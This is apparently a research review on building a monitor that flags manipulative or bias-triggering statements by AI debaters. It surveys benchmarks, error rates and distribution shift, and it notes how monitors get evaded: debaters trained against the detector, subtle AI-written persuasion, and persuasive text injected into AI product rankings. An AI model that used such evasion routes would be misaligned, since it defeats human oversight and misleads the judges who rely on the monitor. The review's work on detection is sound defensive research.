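*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) presents CORE, a much smaller model than Centaur, built from a few established principles of psychology. CORE stores whatever its memory failed to predict, forgets gradually, and retrieves what suits the current context. It has 452,608 parameters, compared with Llama's 70 billion, and was not pretrained on ordinary text. After being fitted to the button presses in 137 experiments from Psych-201, it predicted held-out choices better than Centaur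 in 47 of 62 studies. Part of that lead may be due to the data, since Centaur was trained on the smaller Psych-101. Even so, predicting most laboratory choices seems to require very little knowledge of language.

Binz and Schulz also ran simulated participants through the experiments to see whether CORE reproduced the published effects. It reproduced 50 of 67, including 21 of 22 in exploration and reinforcement learning but only 7 of 12 in language and social judgement, and one of its failures was a framing effect in moral dilemmas. Binz and Schulz think many of these tasks depend on knowledge people acquire outside the laboratory, which CORE lacks. Centaur might do better here because it has Llama's knowledge. But framing is one of the main biases Bob should catch, and CORE's results show that a model can predict choices well across dozens of studies and still miss a framing effect.

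### Could the model serve as a simulated reader?

Perhaps the best use of such a model would be as a simulated judge. It would predict the verdict after a debater's actual words, then predict it again after a neutral paraphrase, and Bob would compare the two. Let c be the debate so far, x a subclaim, and x′ a paraphrase that gives the same evidence in neutral language. The score is

s(x) = P(judge picks the speaker's side | c, x) − P(judge picks the speaker's side | c, x′)

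and Bob flags x when s(x) exceeds a threshold. This formula is an untested illustration.

Eve's subclaim "Every serious engineer already knows this bridge is sound" could be paraphrased as "Engineers consider this bridge sound". If the model predicts that 56% of judges would side with Eve after the original and 50% after the paraphrase, the score is 0.06. Zaman's suggested threshold of 0.7 would be far too high for this kind of score, since even rewriting one side's speeches moved real verdicts by less than ten percentage points in the detective-story debates.

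This use fits the training data better than asking for a verdict on manipulation, because the model only has to predict a choice. It also needs no manipulation labels for training, and researchers can check the predicted shift against real readers. But it depends on several assumptions:

1. The paraphrase changes the presentation and leaves the evidence alone. This is difficult even in the example. "Every serious engineer" claims more than "engineers", so part of the shift could be a fair response to a stronger claim.
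2. The model can predict verdicts on argumentative prose. None of the tests of Centaur or CORE described above used a debate.
3. The model gets the difference between the two predictions right. If each prediction can be wrong by five points, a real shift of three points may disappear, unless the errors are similar for both versions and cancel out.
4. The model can manage without a long history of the judge's choices.
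5. The simulated judge is similar enough to the real ones.
6. A shift caused by wording is a bad sign, though a fair warning can cause one too.

The third assumption, about the difference between predictions, is probably the most doubtful. Training rewards a model for predicting each choice, and most of what makes a choice predictable (the question, the evidence and the judge's prior beliefs) is the same in both versions. A model could therefore score well overall while responding wrongly to the wording, as CORE did with the framing effect.

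Some evidence suggests that simulated judges may not match particular real judges well. Binz and colleagues added facts about each Psych-201 participant to the models' input, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results. This hardly changed how well the models predicted individuals (d between −0.02 and 0.02). *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) similarly reports that "digital twins", which are models meant to imitate particular people, do not yet reproduce those people's views. Debate may not need such precision, because a model of the average judge could catch the errors that many judges share, provided that the average participant in the data resembles the people who judge the debates.

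The simulated reader would also be unreliable if debaters trained against it. They could learn wording that sways people without changing the model's predictions, and Bob's scores would fall even though manipulation had not.

### Having a bias and recognising one

Much research on cognitive bias in language models examines whether the models themselves make biased decisions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) evaluates 20 models with a benchmark of 30,000 tests for 30 biases. The tests compare a model's decisions in different versions of a scenario, for example with and without an irrelevant number that might act as an anchor. Each bias appeared in at least some of the models.

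A result like this doesn't show whether a model would detect a debater using an anchor on somebody else. People can explain the sunk cost fallacy and still sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. Similarly, a model might accurately label anchors in other people's arguments while its own estimates drift towards them, or it might resist every anchor but fail to predict that they would sway most readers.

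Bob should therefore have the same biases as the judges if it is a simulated reader, since it needs to make the mistakes they would make. If Bob is instead a detector that reads a passage and labels it, those biases are at best unnecessary, and they could be harmful if they led it to accept arguments it should flag. The Psych-201 results suggest that training that makes a model reason better also tends to make it a slightly worse simulated reader, so a developer might need two separate models.

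The next table shows what each kind of data records. Its last row is BAIT, Fettach and De Bie's set of labelled news articles.

| Data | Input | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Psych-101 | A task and a participant's earlier choices | The participant's next choice |
| The 30,000-test benchmark | Different versions of a decision scenario | Whether the tested model's own decision shifts |
| BAIT | A news article | Which passages contain a bias trigger |

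Only BAIT contains the kind of answer Bob has to give about a passage. A model could do well on Psych-101 or the benchmark and still be unable to find the triggers in an article.

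## How well do current models spot bias triggers in real text?

Current language models can often detect that a news article contains a bias trigger, but they usually mark the wrong passages. Bob has to judge individual statements, so the second result matters more for him. The most direct evidence comes from BAIT, the set of labelled news articles on which Fettach and De Bie compared six models with human annotators in October 2026.

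### Cues and triggers

The 50 articles average about 750 words and are a random sample from a larger English collection about COVID-19, climate change, migration and the war in Ukraine. Annotators looked for nine triggers. Their codebook distinguishes each trigger from its cues, which are text features that often accompany the trigger but also appear in fair writing.

| Trigger | Cue that is not enough | What makes it a trigger |
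|---|---|---|
| Illusory Truth | A subject keeps coming up | The same claim appears at least twice, even if reworded |
| Negativity Bias | Bad news | Harm gets more weight or stronger language than the facts support |
| Bandwagon Effect | A poll result | The popularity of a view puts pressure on the reader to share it |
| Authority Bias | A quoted expert | The expert's standing replaces evidence |
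| Stereotyping | A statistic about a group | An unqualified claim gives all members a fixed trait |
| Declinism | Something has got worse | The comparison is with an idealised past whose problems are left out |
| Identifiable Victim Effect | One person's story | The story takes the place of figures about everyone affected |
| Illusory Correlation | One event follows another | The article treats the sequence as cause and effect without justification |
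| Hindsight Bias | A look back at a failure | The outcome appears to have been obvious all along |

The difference often depends on information outside the passage, as with Dr Marsh's warning, so a detector that sees one subclaim at a time could not apply the codebook properly.

Fettach and De Bie left out biases that exist only in the reader's mind. Confirmation bias, for example, depends on what a particular reader already believes, so it can't be detected from a passage alone. The same seems true of belief bias, which Irving and colleagues single out as a danger for debate, so even a perfect detector of these nine triggers would miss it.

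Two trained annotators, one with a master's degree in psychology and the other a linguistics student, labelled every article independently. Fettach then reviewed their labels and settled disagreements to produce the reference labels. The annotators' agreement on which triggers an article contained averaged a Cohen's κ of 0.53. Cohen's κ is the amount by which agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the most it could exceed chance. The annotators agreed about the Bandwagon Effect in 45 of 50 articles (90%), but they marked it so rarely that chance would have produced 87% agreement. The κ for that trigger is therefore only (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.23.

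The annotators' average F1 for the passages themselves was 0.50, counted word by word. F1 is twice the number of matching items divided by the total number of items in the two sets, so both false alarms and misses lower it. Some of the disagreement was about how much negativity counts as bias. One annotator found Negativity Bias in 24 articles and the other in 11.

### Finding the article and finding the passage

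The six models were GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3, Grok 4.5, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek-V4. Each received instructions alone at first, then instructions with three or ten labelled articles as examples. A marked trigger counted as correct if it was of the right kind and its text overlapped the reference trigger's text with an F1 of at least 0.5.

| Measure | Models, no examples | Models, ten examples | Annotator against annotator |
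|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for which triggers an article contains | 0.45–0.62 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.745 |
| Articles with exactly the right set of triggers | 0–7% | 5–13% | 36% |
| F1 for locating individual triggers | 0.06–0.15 | 0.17–0.22 | 0.50 |

The models score nearly as well as people in the first row, which is a fairly easy test. Illusory Truth appears in 45 of the 50 articles, so a program that flagged it every time would score 0.95 on that trigger, above the models' average of 0.89. A program that answered Illusory Truth, Negativity Bias and Authority Bias for every article would score 0.58 overall. If each trigger counts equally, the models do much better than this second program, whose score drops to 0.24. The models score 0.54 to 0.60 with ten examples, and the annotators score 0.64.

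Locating triggers is closer to Bob's job, and the best model at it, Grok 4.5, reached less than half the human score. It marked about ten triggers per article. The published figures imply that about two of the ten were right, and that it missed about six of the eight triggers in each article. Across all six models, between 14% and 24% of the marked triggers were right, and the false negative rate was between 75% and 84%. A false positive rate can't be calculated, because there is no fixed count of non-trigger passages when models can mark any stretch of text.

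Illusory Truth also raises the scores for locating triggers. Without it, the models score between 0.12 and 0.16, compared with 0.44 for the annotators. Almost all Illusory Truth triggers (142 of 147) consist of two or more separate passages, so a detector that scored subclaims separately would have to rely on the other eight trigger types, where the models are weakest.

### Which mistakes do the models make?

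With ten examples, the models flagged three triggers too often and one too rarely. The last column gives the smallest average error rate consistent with the counts. It assumes the models found every real case of the three over-flagged triggers and raised no false alarms for the other one.

| Trigger | Articles containing it | Articles flagged, on average | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity Bias | 23 | 39 | 59% of the 27 articles without it flagged |
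| Authority Bias | 19 | 30 | 35% of the 31 articles without it flagged |
| Declinism | 6 | 10.5 | 10% of the 44 articles without it flagged |
| Hindsight Bias | 11 | 7.5 | 32% of the 11 articles with it missed |

The true rates are probably higher. The models' average F1 for detecting Authority Bias was 0.55, which suggests that they found about 13 or 14 of the 19 articles with it (a false negative rate of roughly 30%) and flagged about 16 of the 31 without it (a false positive rate of roughly 50%). The models also differed. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged Hindsight Bias in only 1.7 articles on average, so it missed at least 85% of the cases.

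For the three triggers flagged too often, only 9.2% of the flagged passages matched a reference passage of the same kind, compared with 26.9% for the other six. Of the passages flagged for those three, 60.8% were in text that no annotator had marked for any bias. The rest overlapped an annotated trigger too little to count as a match or fell on a trigger of another kind.

Fettach and De Bie then found that the passages the models flagged in unmarked text contained the cue two to three times as often as random stretches of the same length. For example, 59% of the passages wrongly flagged as Authority Bias contained a term such as "expert", "study" or "according to", compared with 26% of random text. The models seem to respond to the cue and give too little weight to the conditions that turn it into a trigger.

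For example, all six models marked the sentence about a public health agency, mentioned earlier, as Authority Bias, even though naming the agency helps readers check the claim. The same article contains no triggers, but all six models also marked its report of a death toll as Negativity Bias. The article states the number without dwelling on it or using alarming language.

This kind of mistake could be serious in the bridge debate. Alice's best evidence is that the March inspection found cracks in two of the six main supports. Her sentence cites an official source and reports bad news, so it has the cues for both Authority Bias and Negativity Bias. A detector that relied on cues might flag it, but would miss Eve's 99.9% figure, which is misleading but calmly stated.

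BAIT has only four articles with no triggers, too few to estimate precisely how often a model flags such articles. If a model flagged all four, the 95% confidence interval for the true false positive rate would run from about 40% to 100%. If it flagged none, the interval would run from 0% to about 60%. The false positive rates for single triggers are based on more articles, though still not many (27 without Negativity Bias, for instance).

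### Could better instructions fix this?

The models received only a one-line definition of each trigger, while the annotators had the full codebook. Fettach and De Bie also didn't train the models on the task or turn on any reasoning mode. The short definition of Declinism left out the requirement that the text omit the past's problems, which may explain some of the false alarms. But the models also overused the Authority Bias and Negativity Bias labels, even though their definitions included the qualifiers "beyond what the evidence supports" and "disproportionate weight", respectively.

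Five of the six models located triggers significantly better when given ten examples, so fuller instructions or training might help further. GPT-5.6 also lost some points because formatting problems made 13% of its answers with ten examples unusable, and these were counted as finding nothing. These results are therefore a poor guide to how well a purpose-built detector could do.

Bob's task would be easier in one respect, because the argument is already divided into subclaims and he doesn't have to find where a trigger begins and ends. That would remove the errors where a flag only loosely overlaps the marked trigger, but not the flags on text that nobody had marked.

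Repeating the same request also changed the answers, even with the models' randomness set to zero where possible. Over three runs without examples, each model returned identical triggers for only one to nine of the 50 articles. Overall scores hardly changed, but a debater could reasonably object if Bob flagged a statement on one run and not on the next.

The reference labels are uncertain too, because they describe a generic reader and nobody tested them on real readers. They might include triggers that don't sway people and miss some that do, so some of the models' "false alarms" might be correct.

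### Persuasion techniques in news and politics

Researchers have tested detectors for longer on persuasion techniques, such as loaded language or appeals to fear, than on bias triggers. These rhetorical devices overlap little with bias triggers, as the earlier comparison on BAIT's articles showed, but the tests still show whether models make similar mistakes on a related task.

*Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) tested 17 language models on identifying which of 14 techniques each news article contained. It reports both the false positive and false negative rates for GPT-4o, which imply that the correct answer was "yes" for about 34% of the article-technique pairs. The other models' false positive rates can be calculated from that figure and their precision and sensitivity.

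| Model and instruction | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, list the techniques | 38% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, list the techniques | 35% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1, list the techniques | 32% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1, list and explain the techniques | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5, further trained on the task | 9% | 55% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best F1, at 0.64, but the two rows for GPT-4.1 are more useful for designing Bob. Asking GPT-4.1 to explain each technique nearly eliminated misses, but only because it then flagged almost everything, as it would with a much lower threshold. A developer who checked only the misses would think the new instruction was a great improvement.

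Models given the same task can also err in opposite directions. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini marked persuasion techniques more often than expert annotators did, while Gemini 2.5 Flash marked them less often. A threshold or instruction that works for one model may therefore not work for its replacement.

Parliamentary speeches are closer to debate than news articles are. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026), Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues labelled 25 techniques in Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and in Russian social media posts. Five language models, given no examples, had F1 scores between 0.25 and 0.40 when sorting sentences into six broad groups of techniques. The paper reports only F1 for these tests, so the two error rates can't be calculated.

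About half of the parliamentary sentences contained at least one technique (50% in Bulgarian and 46% in Polish). A perfect detector of persuasion techniques would therefore flag about half of an ordinary parliamentary debate, including many sentences that treat the listener fairly. Annotators found some techniques especially difficult because they had to remember what came earlier. To recognise a straw man, for example, they had to compare a speaker's version of an opposing argument with the original. Bob would need the opponent's speeches as well as the subclaim to make that comparison.

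Training on labelled text helps, though unevenly. *Hidden Persuasion* (Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych, 2025) describes a 2025 competition on detecting manipulation in Ukrainian and Russian Telegram posts. The best systems located manipulative passages with an F1 of 0.60 to 0.64. That is far above BAIT's scores, but these systems were trained on 3,822 posts and didn't have to name the technique when marking a passage. The top three scored between 0.46 and 0.49 when they had to name the techniques in a post. Akhynko and colleagues' own system scored 0.78 on loaded language, which was common in the data, but only 0.22 on bandwagon appeals and 0.29 on straw men.

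*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a publicly available tool for journalists and fact-checkers that highlights persuasion techniques in web pages. It is part of a browser extension with more than 140,000 users. Across 23 techniques and nine languages, its average F1 is 0.24 if every technique counts equally and 0.42 if common ones count for more. Users can move a slider to show only the more confident flags. Weak flags may still help a professional decide what to check more closely, but a judge who never sees the flagged subclaims cannot correct them.

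### Manipulation in conversation

Other detectors are designed to find mental manipulation, such as guilt-tripping or making people doubt their own memory. MentalManip, one of the first datasets for this task, contains about 4,000 dialogues from films. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) added ReaMent, which contains 5,000 conversations from web videos, and also used LegalCon, which contains 1,038 courtroom exchanges.

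They compared large models given only instructions with small models that they trained on each dataset. A larger model wrote extra training dialogues and explained the correct labels. Explanations of why a conversation is innocent tend to be uninformative, so the larger model also wrote faulty explanations and then corrected them to give the small models more to learn from. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat and the trained version of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model from Microsoft. The GPT-5 Chat rates were calculated from its precision and sensitivity, and the others from published counts.

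| Test dialogues | GPT-5 Chat: false positive rate | GPT-5 Chat: false negative rate | Trained Phi: false positive rate | Trained Phi: false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalManip (films) | 80% | 4% | 44% | 14% |
| ReaMent (web videos) | 84% | 6% | 23% | 17% |
| LegalCon (courtrooms) | 5% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

GPT-5 Chat classified 72.6% of the film dialogues correctly, but a program that always answered "manipulative" would have scored 69%. On the web videos, the two differed by less than one percentage point. These were the clearer cases, because the ReaMent test used only conversations on which all three annotators agreed.

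In the courtroom exchanges, GPT-5 Chat instead missed more than half of the manipulation. Perhaps pressure looks normal where lawyers are expected to press witnesses. If so, the model might miss manipulation in a formal debate for the same reason. Training reduced the misses in the courtroom exchanges. It also reduced false alarms on the films and web videos, but caused more misses there. These results give some reason to expect that a detector trained on labelled debates would outperform one given only instructions.

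Naming the technique is again harder than noticing that something is wrong. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 220 group conversations from the reality show *Survivor*, with 11 types of manipulation. Given only instructions, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.20 and a sensitivity of 0.31. The paper's own method has the model list what each person says and does, then infer what they want. This raised precision to 0.31 but lowered sensitivity to 0.20, so the model made fewer false accusations but missed more manipulation. The paper also reports an F1 of 0.37 for this method, which is impossible if all three figures use the same kind of average, because F1 cannot exceed both precision and sensitivity. The claimed overall improvement is therefore doubtful.

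### Why do some bias detectors look almost perfect?

Two studies report much better results from carefully written instructions. In one of them, *Cognitive Bias Detection Using Advanced Prompt Engineering*, Lemieux, Behr and colleagues (2025) gave the model Mixtral detailed instructions for finding six biases and fallacies, including confirmation bias, circular reasoning and straw men. Its accuracy was between 96% and 100% on each. For circular reasoning, it judged all 373 texts correctly with the detailed instructions, but only 209 with a simple one.

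Part of this success probably comes from how Lemieux and colleagues produced their reference labels. Annotators saw the model's answer and decided whether it was right, and people who see a plausible answer first may be inclined to accept it. BAIT's annotators, by contrast, labelled the articles without seeing any model's answers. Most of the texts in Lemieux and colleagues' sample also lacked the bias in question, so a detector could reach high accuracy by usually answering "no". The team doesn't report how the errors divide between false alarms and misses, so neither error rate can be calculated.

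Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a Llama model to label eight biases in 1,532 comments from an experiment in which AI accounts secretly argued with people on Reddit. The model's agreement with two annotators was κ = 0.90 and 0.92. But here too the annotators were correcting the model's own labels, on 400 examples that Jaidka and Ahmed had also used to improve the model's instructions. They call the resulting accuracy an upper bound on the model's accuracy on new examples.

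Jaidka and Ahmed's list of early mistakes is perhaps more useful than the final score. The model had flagged hedged claims as overconfident and had also flagged comments that merely described a bias in someone else's reasoning, so they added explicit rules against both. The second mistake would be especially harmful in a debate, where opponents are supposed to counter manipulative arguments by exposing them. If Alice replied, "Eve says every serious engineer agrees, but she hasn't named one", a detector that makes this mistake could flag Alice for repeating the appeal she was rebutting.

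## Do detectors keep working on new topics, genres and AI-written arguments?

A detector's error rates describe its performance on the texts its developers tested it on. The detectors discussed so far come from work on news, films, social media and parliamentary speeches, not on debates between AI models. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data used to develop a detector and the data it is later applied to. This shift can change both error rates even when the model and the threshold stay the same.

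This happens because each rate is an average over different kinds of text. Suppose Bob flags 2% of plain factual statements and 40% of forceful but fair ones. If 5% of the fair statements are forceful and the rest are plain, his false positive rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 4%. In a debate where half the fair statements are forceful, it is 21%. The false negative rate similarly depends on the mix of manipulative statements.

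### From a laboratory task to a debate

A debate differs in several ways from a psychology experiment and from most labelled text. The table shows which error each difference seems most likely to increase.

| Change | Likely error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short task to long argument | Misses | Some triggers, such as repetition, only show across several statements. |
| Isolated statement to reply in context | Both | Bob needs the opponent's words to recognise a rebuttal or a straw man. |
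| Human author to AI author | Misses, if the AI writes subtly | The text contains fewer of the obvious cues that detectors respond to. |
| Neutral comparison text to an honest opponent | False alarms | Alice also cites experts, warns of danger and attacks the other side's case. |
| Familiar topic to new topic | Either | Words that went with manipulation in the training data may be ordinary words in the new topic. |

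A Bob trained on Psych-101 would face all of these changes at once. Centaur's tests on new tasks, such as a changed cover story or a set of exam questions, involved much smaller changes. Training Bob on labelled news would expose it to some longer text, but most of the other changes would remain.

Topic affects performance even in the simpler task of deciding whether a sentence contains an argument. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (Feger, Boland and Dietze, 2025) tested four language models on 17 datasets. The datasets had similar sentence structure but different topic words, and the models relied partly on those words. They did well on familiar datasets and much worse on unseen ones. Training on several datasets helped, so training Bob on debates about many subjects would probably reduce this problem.

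### Is AI-written persuasion harder to detect?

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, built Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 AI-written persuasive texts in six languages. They started from human texts of three kinds: news articles, posts by diplomats and officials on X, and messages from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. Four language models then wrote new versions of the persuasive texts in four ways:

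- a paraphrase with the same level of persuasion
- a rewrite with subtler persuasion
- a rewrite with stronger persuasion
- a new persuasive text based on a neutral one-sentence summary ("open-ended" generation)

The same four models also served as detectors, judging whether each text contained persuasion. In English, their average F1 was 20% lower on the subtle rewrites than on the human originals, 5% higher on the stronger rewrites and 10% higher on the open-ended texts. It was less than 1% lower on the paraphrases, so AI authorship by itself made little difference. Detection depended mainly on how openly the text tried to persuade. The pattern was the same in the other five languages.

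In these tests, a lower F1 can only mean that the detector missed more persuasive texts. Each test combined 500 persuasive texts with the same 500 human-written non-persuasive ones. Modzelewski and colleagues reused each detector's answers on the non-persuasive texts, so its number of false alarms could not change.

This also makes it possible to work out the two error rates. If a detector finds TP of the 500 persuasive texts and wrongly flags FP of the others, then

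F1 = 2·TP / (TP + FP + 500)

GPT-4.1 Mini had an F1 score of 0.8969 on most sets of open-ended news texts. If it found all 500 persuasive texts, that score means it raised 115 false alarms. That count also fits its other published scores on English news. The table gives the rates calculated this way for all four detectors.

| Detector (English news) | False positive rate, all conditions | False negative rate: human texts | False negative rate: subtle rewrites | False negative rate: open-ended texts |
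|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23% | 28% | 69% | Under 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 23% | 62% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 19% | 36% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 11% | 29% | 0% |

F1 fell by 20% on average, but the false negative rate rose by much more. On news, it about doubled for Gemma and more than doubled for the other three models.

The instructions probably contributed to this. They described the detector as "very conservative" and told it to answer "No" when it was not fully sure, and a detector is likely to be unsure about subtle persuasion. A more permissive instruction might catch more of it, but would probably raise the false positive rates, which were already between 23% and 46%.

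It is also unclear how many of these misses would matter in a debate. Annotators found that nearly 98% of a sample of 400 generated texts met the criteria for persuasion, but the study didn't measure whether the subtle versions still influenced readers. A rewrite that replaces a loaded word with a neutral one may be fairer as well as harder to detect, and Bob might be right to let it through. Persuasion is also a much broader category than manipulation. The detectors' instructions listed "justification" as a form of persuasion, and the annotation guidelines define it as supporting a statement with an explanation or appeal. Alice's argument from the cracks in the bridge would therefore count as persuasion.

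Persuaficial contains short texts rather than conversations, and AI conversations can differ from human ones in form as well as wording. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) describes conversations between AI agents that typically last 10 turns and go straight to persuasion. In a comparable human set, where one person asks another to donate to charity, conversations average 20 turns and include small talk and goodbyes. A detector developed on one kind would have had few examples of the other to learn from.

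### How do the errors change between genres?

The false alarms stayed fixed within each of the three English sources but differed greatly between them. The next table shows the same calculation for all three.

| Detector | False positive rate: news | False positive rate: diplomats' posts | False positive rate: ChangeMyView |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23% | 31% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 41% | 93% |
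| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 60% | 95% |

ChangeMyView is the closest of the three to debate, and the detectors flagged nearly all of its texts. Many of these flags may be reasonable answers to the question the detectors received, since even the texts labelled non-persuasive come from a forum devoted to changing minds. But a detector that flags 95% of one group and nearly all of the other gives a judge almost no information. F1 also obscures this problem, because a program that always answered "yes" would score 0.667 on a test that is half persuasive. Gemini 2.0 Flash got the same score on the human-written ChangeMyView texts.

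Those detectors were given only instructions. Training on labelled examples can introduce a different problem. *CoCoLoFa* (2024) shows this for logical fallacies, using a dataset of 7,706 comments on news articles that crowd workers wrote with help from GPT-4, some with an assigned fallacy and some without. The study trained two small language models, BERT and a version of RoBERTa, on either this dataset or an existing set of Reddit comments, then tested each trained model on both datasets.

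| Test data | Model | Trained on the same dataset: precision | Trained on the same dataset: false negative rate | Trained on the other dataset: precision | Trained on the other dataset: false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa | BERT | 83% | 11% | 62% | 11% |
| CoCoLoFa | RoBERTa | 82% | 14% | 62% | 4% |
| Reddit | BERT | 66% | 31% | 61% | 36% |
| Reddit | RoBERTa | 63% | 20% | 63% | 50% |

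In the first row, performance fell entirely because of false alarms. The CoCoLoFa test set has 481 comments with a fallacy and 317 without, so BERT's figures imply that its false positive rate rose from about 28% to about 83%. In the last row, performance fell entirely because of misses, which rose from 20% to 50%. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector will become too strict or too lenient on new data, even when the task has the same name.

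CoCoLoFa also tested the detectors on 500 real *New York Times* comments labelled by one expert. BERT trained on CoCoLoFa found 64% of the comments with one of the eight target fallacies, but only 18% of its flags were right. Precision rose to 45% when flags on comments with any other fallacy the expert noticed also counted as correct. Some of the fall in precision from 83% may reflect rarer fallacies in the new sample, because precision drops with prevalence even if the false-positive and false-negative rates stay the same.

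Transfer to new datasets can also work well. In *Beyond Logical Forms*, Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026) had the model o4-mini extract typical patterns of fallacious reasoning, such as "because many people do X, X must be good", from textbook-style examples. They then gave o4-mini those patterns as a guide to other datasets, and compared them with patterns drawn from each dataset itself.

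| Test data | No patterns | Textbook patterns | Patterns from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 82.8% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| US presidential election debates | 67.3% | 65.5% | 74.1% |

These figures are accuracies. On Reddit, the textbook patterns worked about as well as the local ones, with a difference of about one comment in a test of only 105. On the televised debates, the textbook patterns were almost nine points worse than the local ones and slightly worse than using no patterns. Emotional language made up 62.5% of the debate test set, so a program that always gave that answer would have come within three points of the textbook patterns. The debate test also contains only fallacies, so it measures whether a model can name them but not how often it would wrongly flag a fair argument.

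Performance also varies widely across genres when models get no task-specific training. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, tested GPT-4 with the same method on five datasets. Its F1 was 0.83 on dialogues from a game about argumentation and 0.20 on propaganda in news. Genre explains only part of this gap, because the news task had 16 categories and the game had six.

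### Honest arguments that resemble fallacies

Training on Reddit may have produced so many false alarms on CoCoLoFa because the two datasets contain different kinds of fair text. For *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) had two annotators examine samples of comments labelled as containing no fallacy. In the Reddit sample, 40% were not arguments, compared with one comment in 30 from CoCoLoFa. A detector trained on Reddit could therefore do fairly well there by flagging comments simply because they make an argument, and it would then flag most of the fair comments in CoCoLoFa.

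Singh and colleagues argue that the usual tests have a more general gap, which is that they include too few sound arguments that resemble fallacies. Many fallacies are faulty versions of a legitimate kind of argument, or "scheme". An appeal to expert opinion, for example, is sound if it cites a climatologist about the climate, but faulty if it cites a talk-show host. A test has to include both sound and faulty appeals to show whether a detector can distinguish them. Across four datasets, the annotators found only 3 such sound counterparts among 183 texts labelled as fair.

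The team therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the missing arguments, one sound argument for each fallacious comment, on the same topic and using the same scheme. A detector trained on CoCoLoFa flagged 16.6% of the dataset's own fair comments but 58.9% of the new arguments. For a detector trained and tested on Reddit, the figures were 5.7% and 62.0%.

The new texts might have been harder only because an AI wrote them. To test this, the team generated a second set with the same model, topics and length, but with a different argument scheme from the original fallacy. The CoCoLoFa detector labelled 85.9% of these as the fallacy matching their new scheme, and only 0.4% as the original one. It had apparently learned to recognise which kind of argument a text uses, but not whether the argument is sound. Three language models given only instructions showed the same pattern, which resembles the reliance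 on surface cues in news articles. The 58.9% figure depends on how the team generated the arguments, but the contrast between the two sets is harder to dismiss.

An honest debater would also appeal to authority often. Suppose Alice says, "The engineer who led the March inspection considers the cracks dangerous," and Eve says, "A famous architect considers the bridge perfectly safe." Alice's source has inspected the bridge and Eve's may know nothing about it, but a detector that only recognises appeals to authority would flag both. Comparing Eve's speeches with encyclopaedia entries would not reveal this problem, because such entries rarely argue for a position.

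### Does a threshold carry over?

Developers often choose a threshold by deciding how many false alarms they can accept on a validation set, which is labelled data held back for this purpose. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this for *SCI-Defense*, a system that protects AI-generated rankings of products and web pages. Sellers can get their product ranked first by adding persuasive text to its listing. In SCI-Defense, a language model scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: authority, social proof, urgency, comparison with rivals, and a narrative that leads the reader to a verdict. The system also runs two simpler checks, one for unnatural text and one for exaggerated relevance.

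Yu and colleagues set the thresholds to allow at most 1% false positives on the validation set. On the test set, the system flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts and caught 89.6% of one kind of attack and 96.2% of another. The false positive rate stayed close to the 1% limit, but the test data came from the same product categories and web subjects as the validation data, so the test involved little change of topic.

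However, the system missed far more attacks on web pages than on Amazon listings. On Amazon, it missed 2.5% of one kind of attack and none of the other. On web pages, it missed 50% of the first kind and 23% of the second, though its false positive rate was lower (0.4%, compared with 1.4% on Amazon). Yu and colleagues suggest that it missed more attacks on web pages because arguments for an informational page sound less like a sales pitch.

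The false positive rate is also low largely because honest listings mostly state sizes, materials and compatible models, and so score close to zero. Only 0.89% of them scored high enough on any device for the main check to flag them, compared with 92.9% of the attacks. The two groups' scores are so far apart that almost any threshold between them would work well.

Debate lacks this advantage. The two devices that contributed most to catching attacks were the guided narrative and the comparison with rivals. Without the guided narrative, the system's detection rates fell to 59% and 40%. But Alice, as a debater, has to compare her case with Eve's and lead the judge to a verdict, so her honest speeches would probably score much closer to Eve's manipulative ones than a plain product description does to an attack. The scoring instructions distinguish a neutral comparison from running down a competitor,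 which might help, but Alice may have good reason to say that Eve's case is weak.

A threshold can fail much worse than this. In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) studied detectors of AI-written text, a different task that also requires choosing a threshold in advance. They set thresholds for two detectors on one collection of student essays, then applied them to a collection from other sources, which included essays by students learning English.

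| Detector | False positive rate, original essays | False positive rate, new essays | Share of AI essays caught, new essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, standard training | 0.99% | 92.88% | 90.14% |
| DeBERTa, training aimed at low false positive rates | 0.99% | 2.98% | 88.98% |

On the new essays, ModernBERT flagged human writing slightly more often than AI writing. Raising the threshold from about 1 to 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 barely helped, leaving a false positive rate of 91%. The scores no longer separated the two groups, so the threshold was not the only problem.

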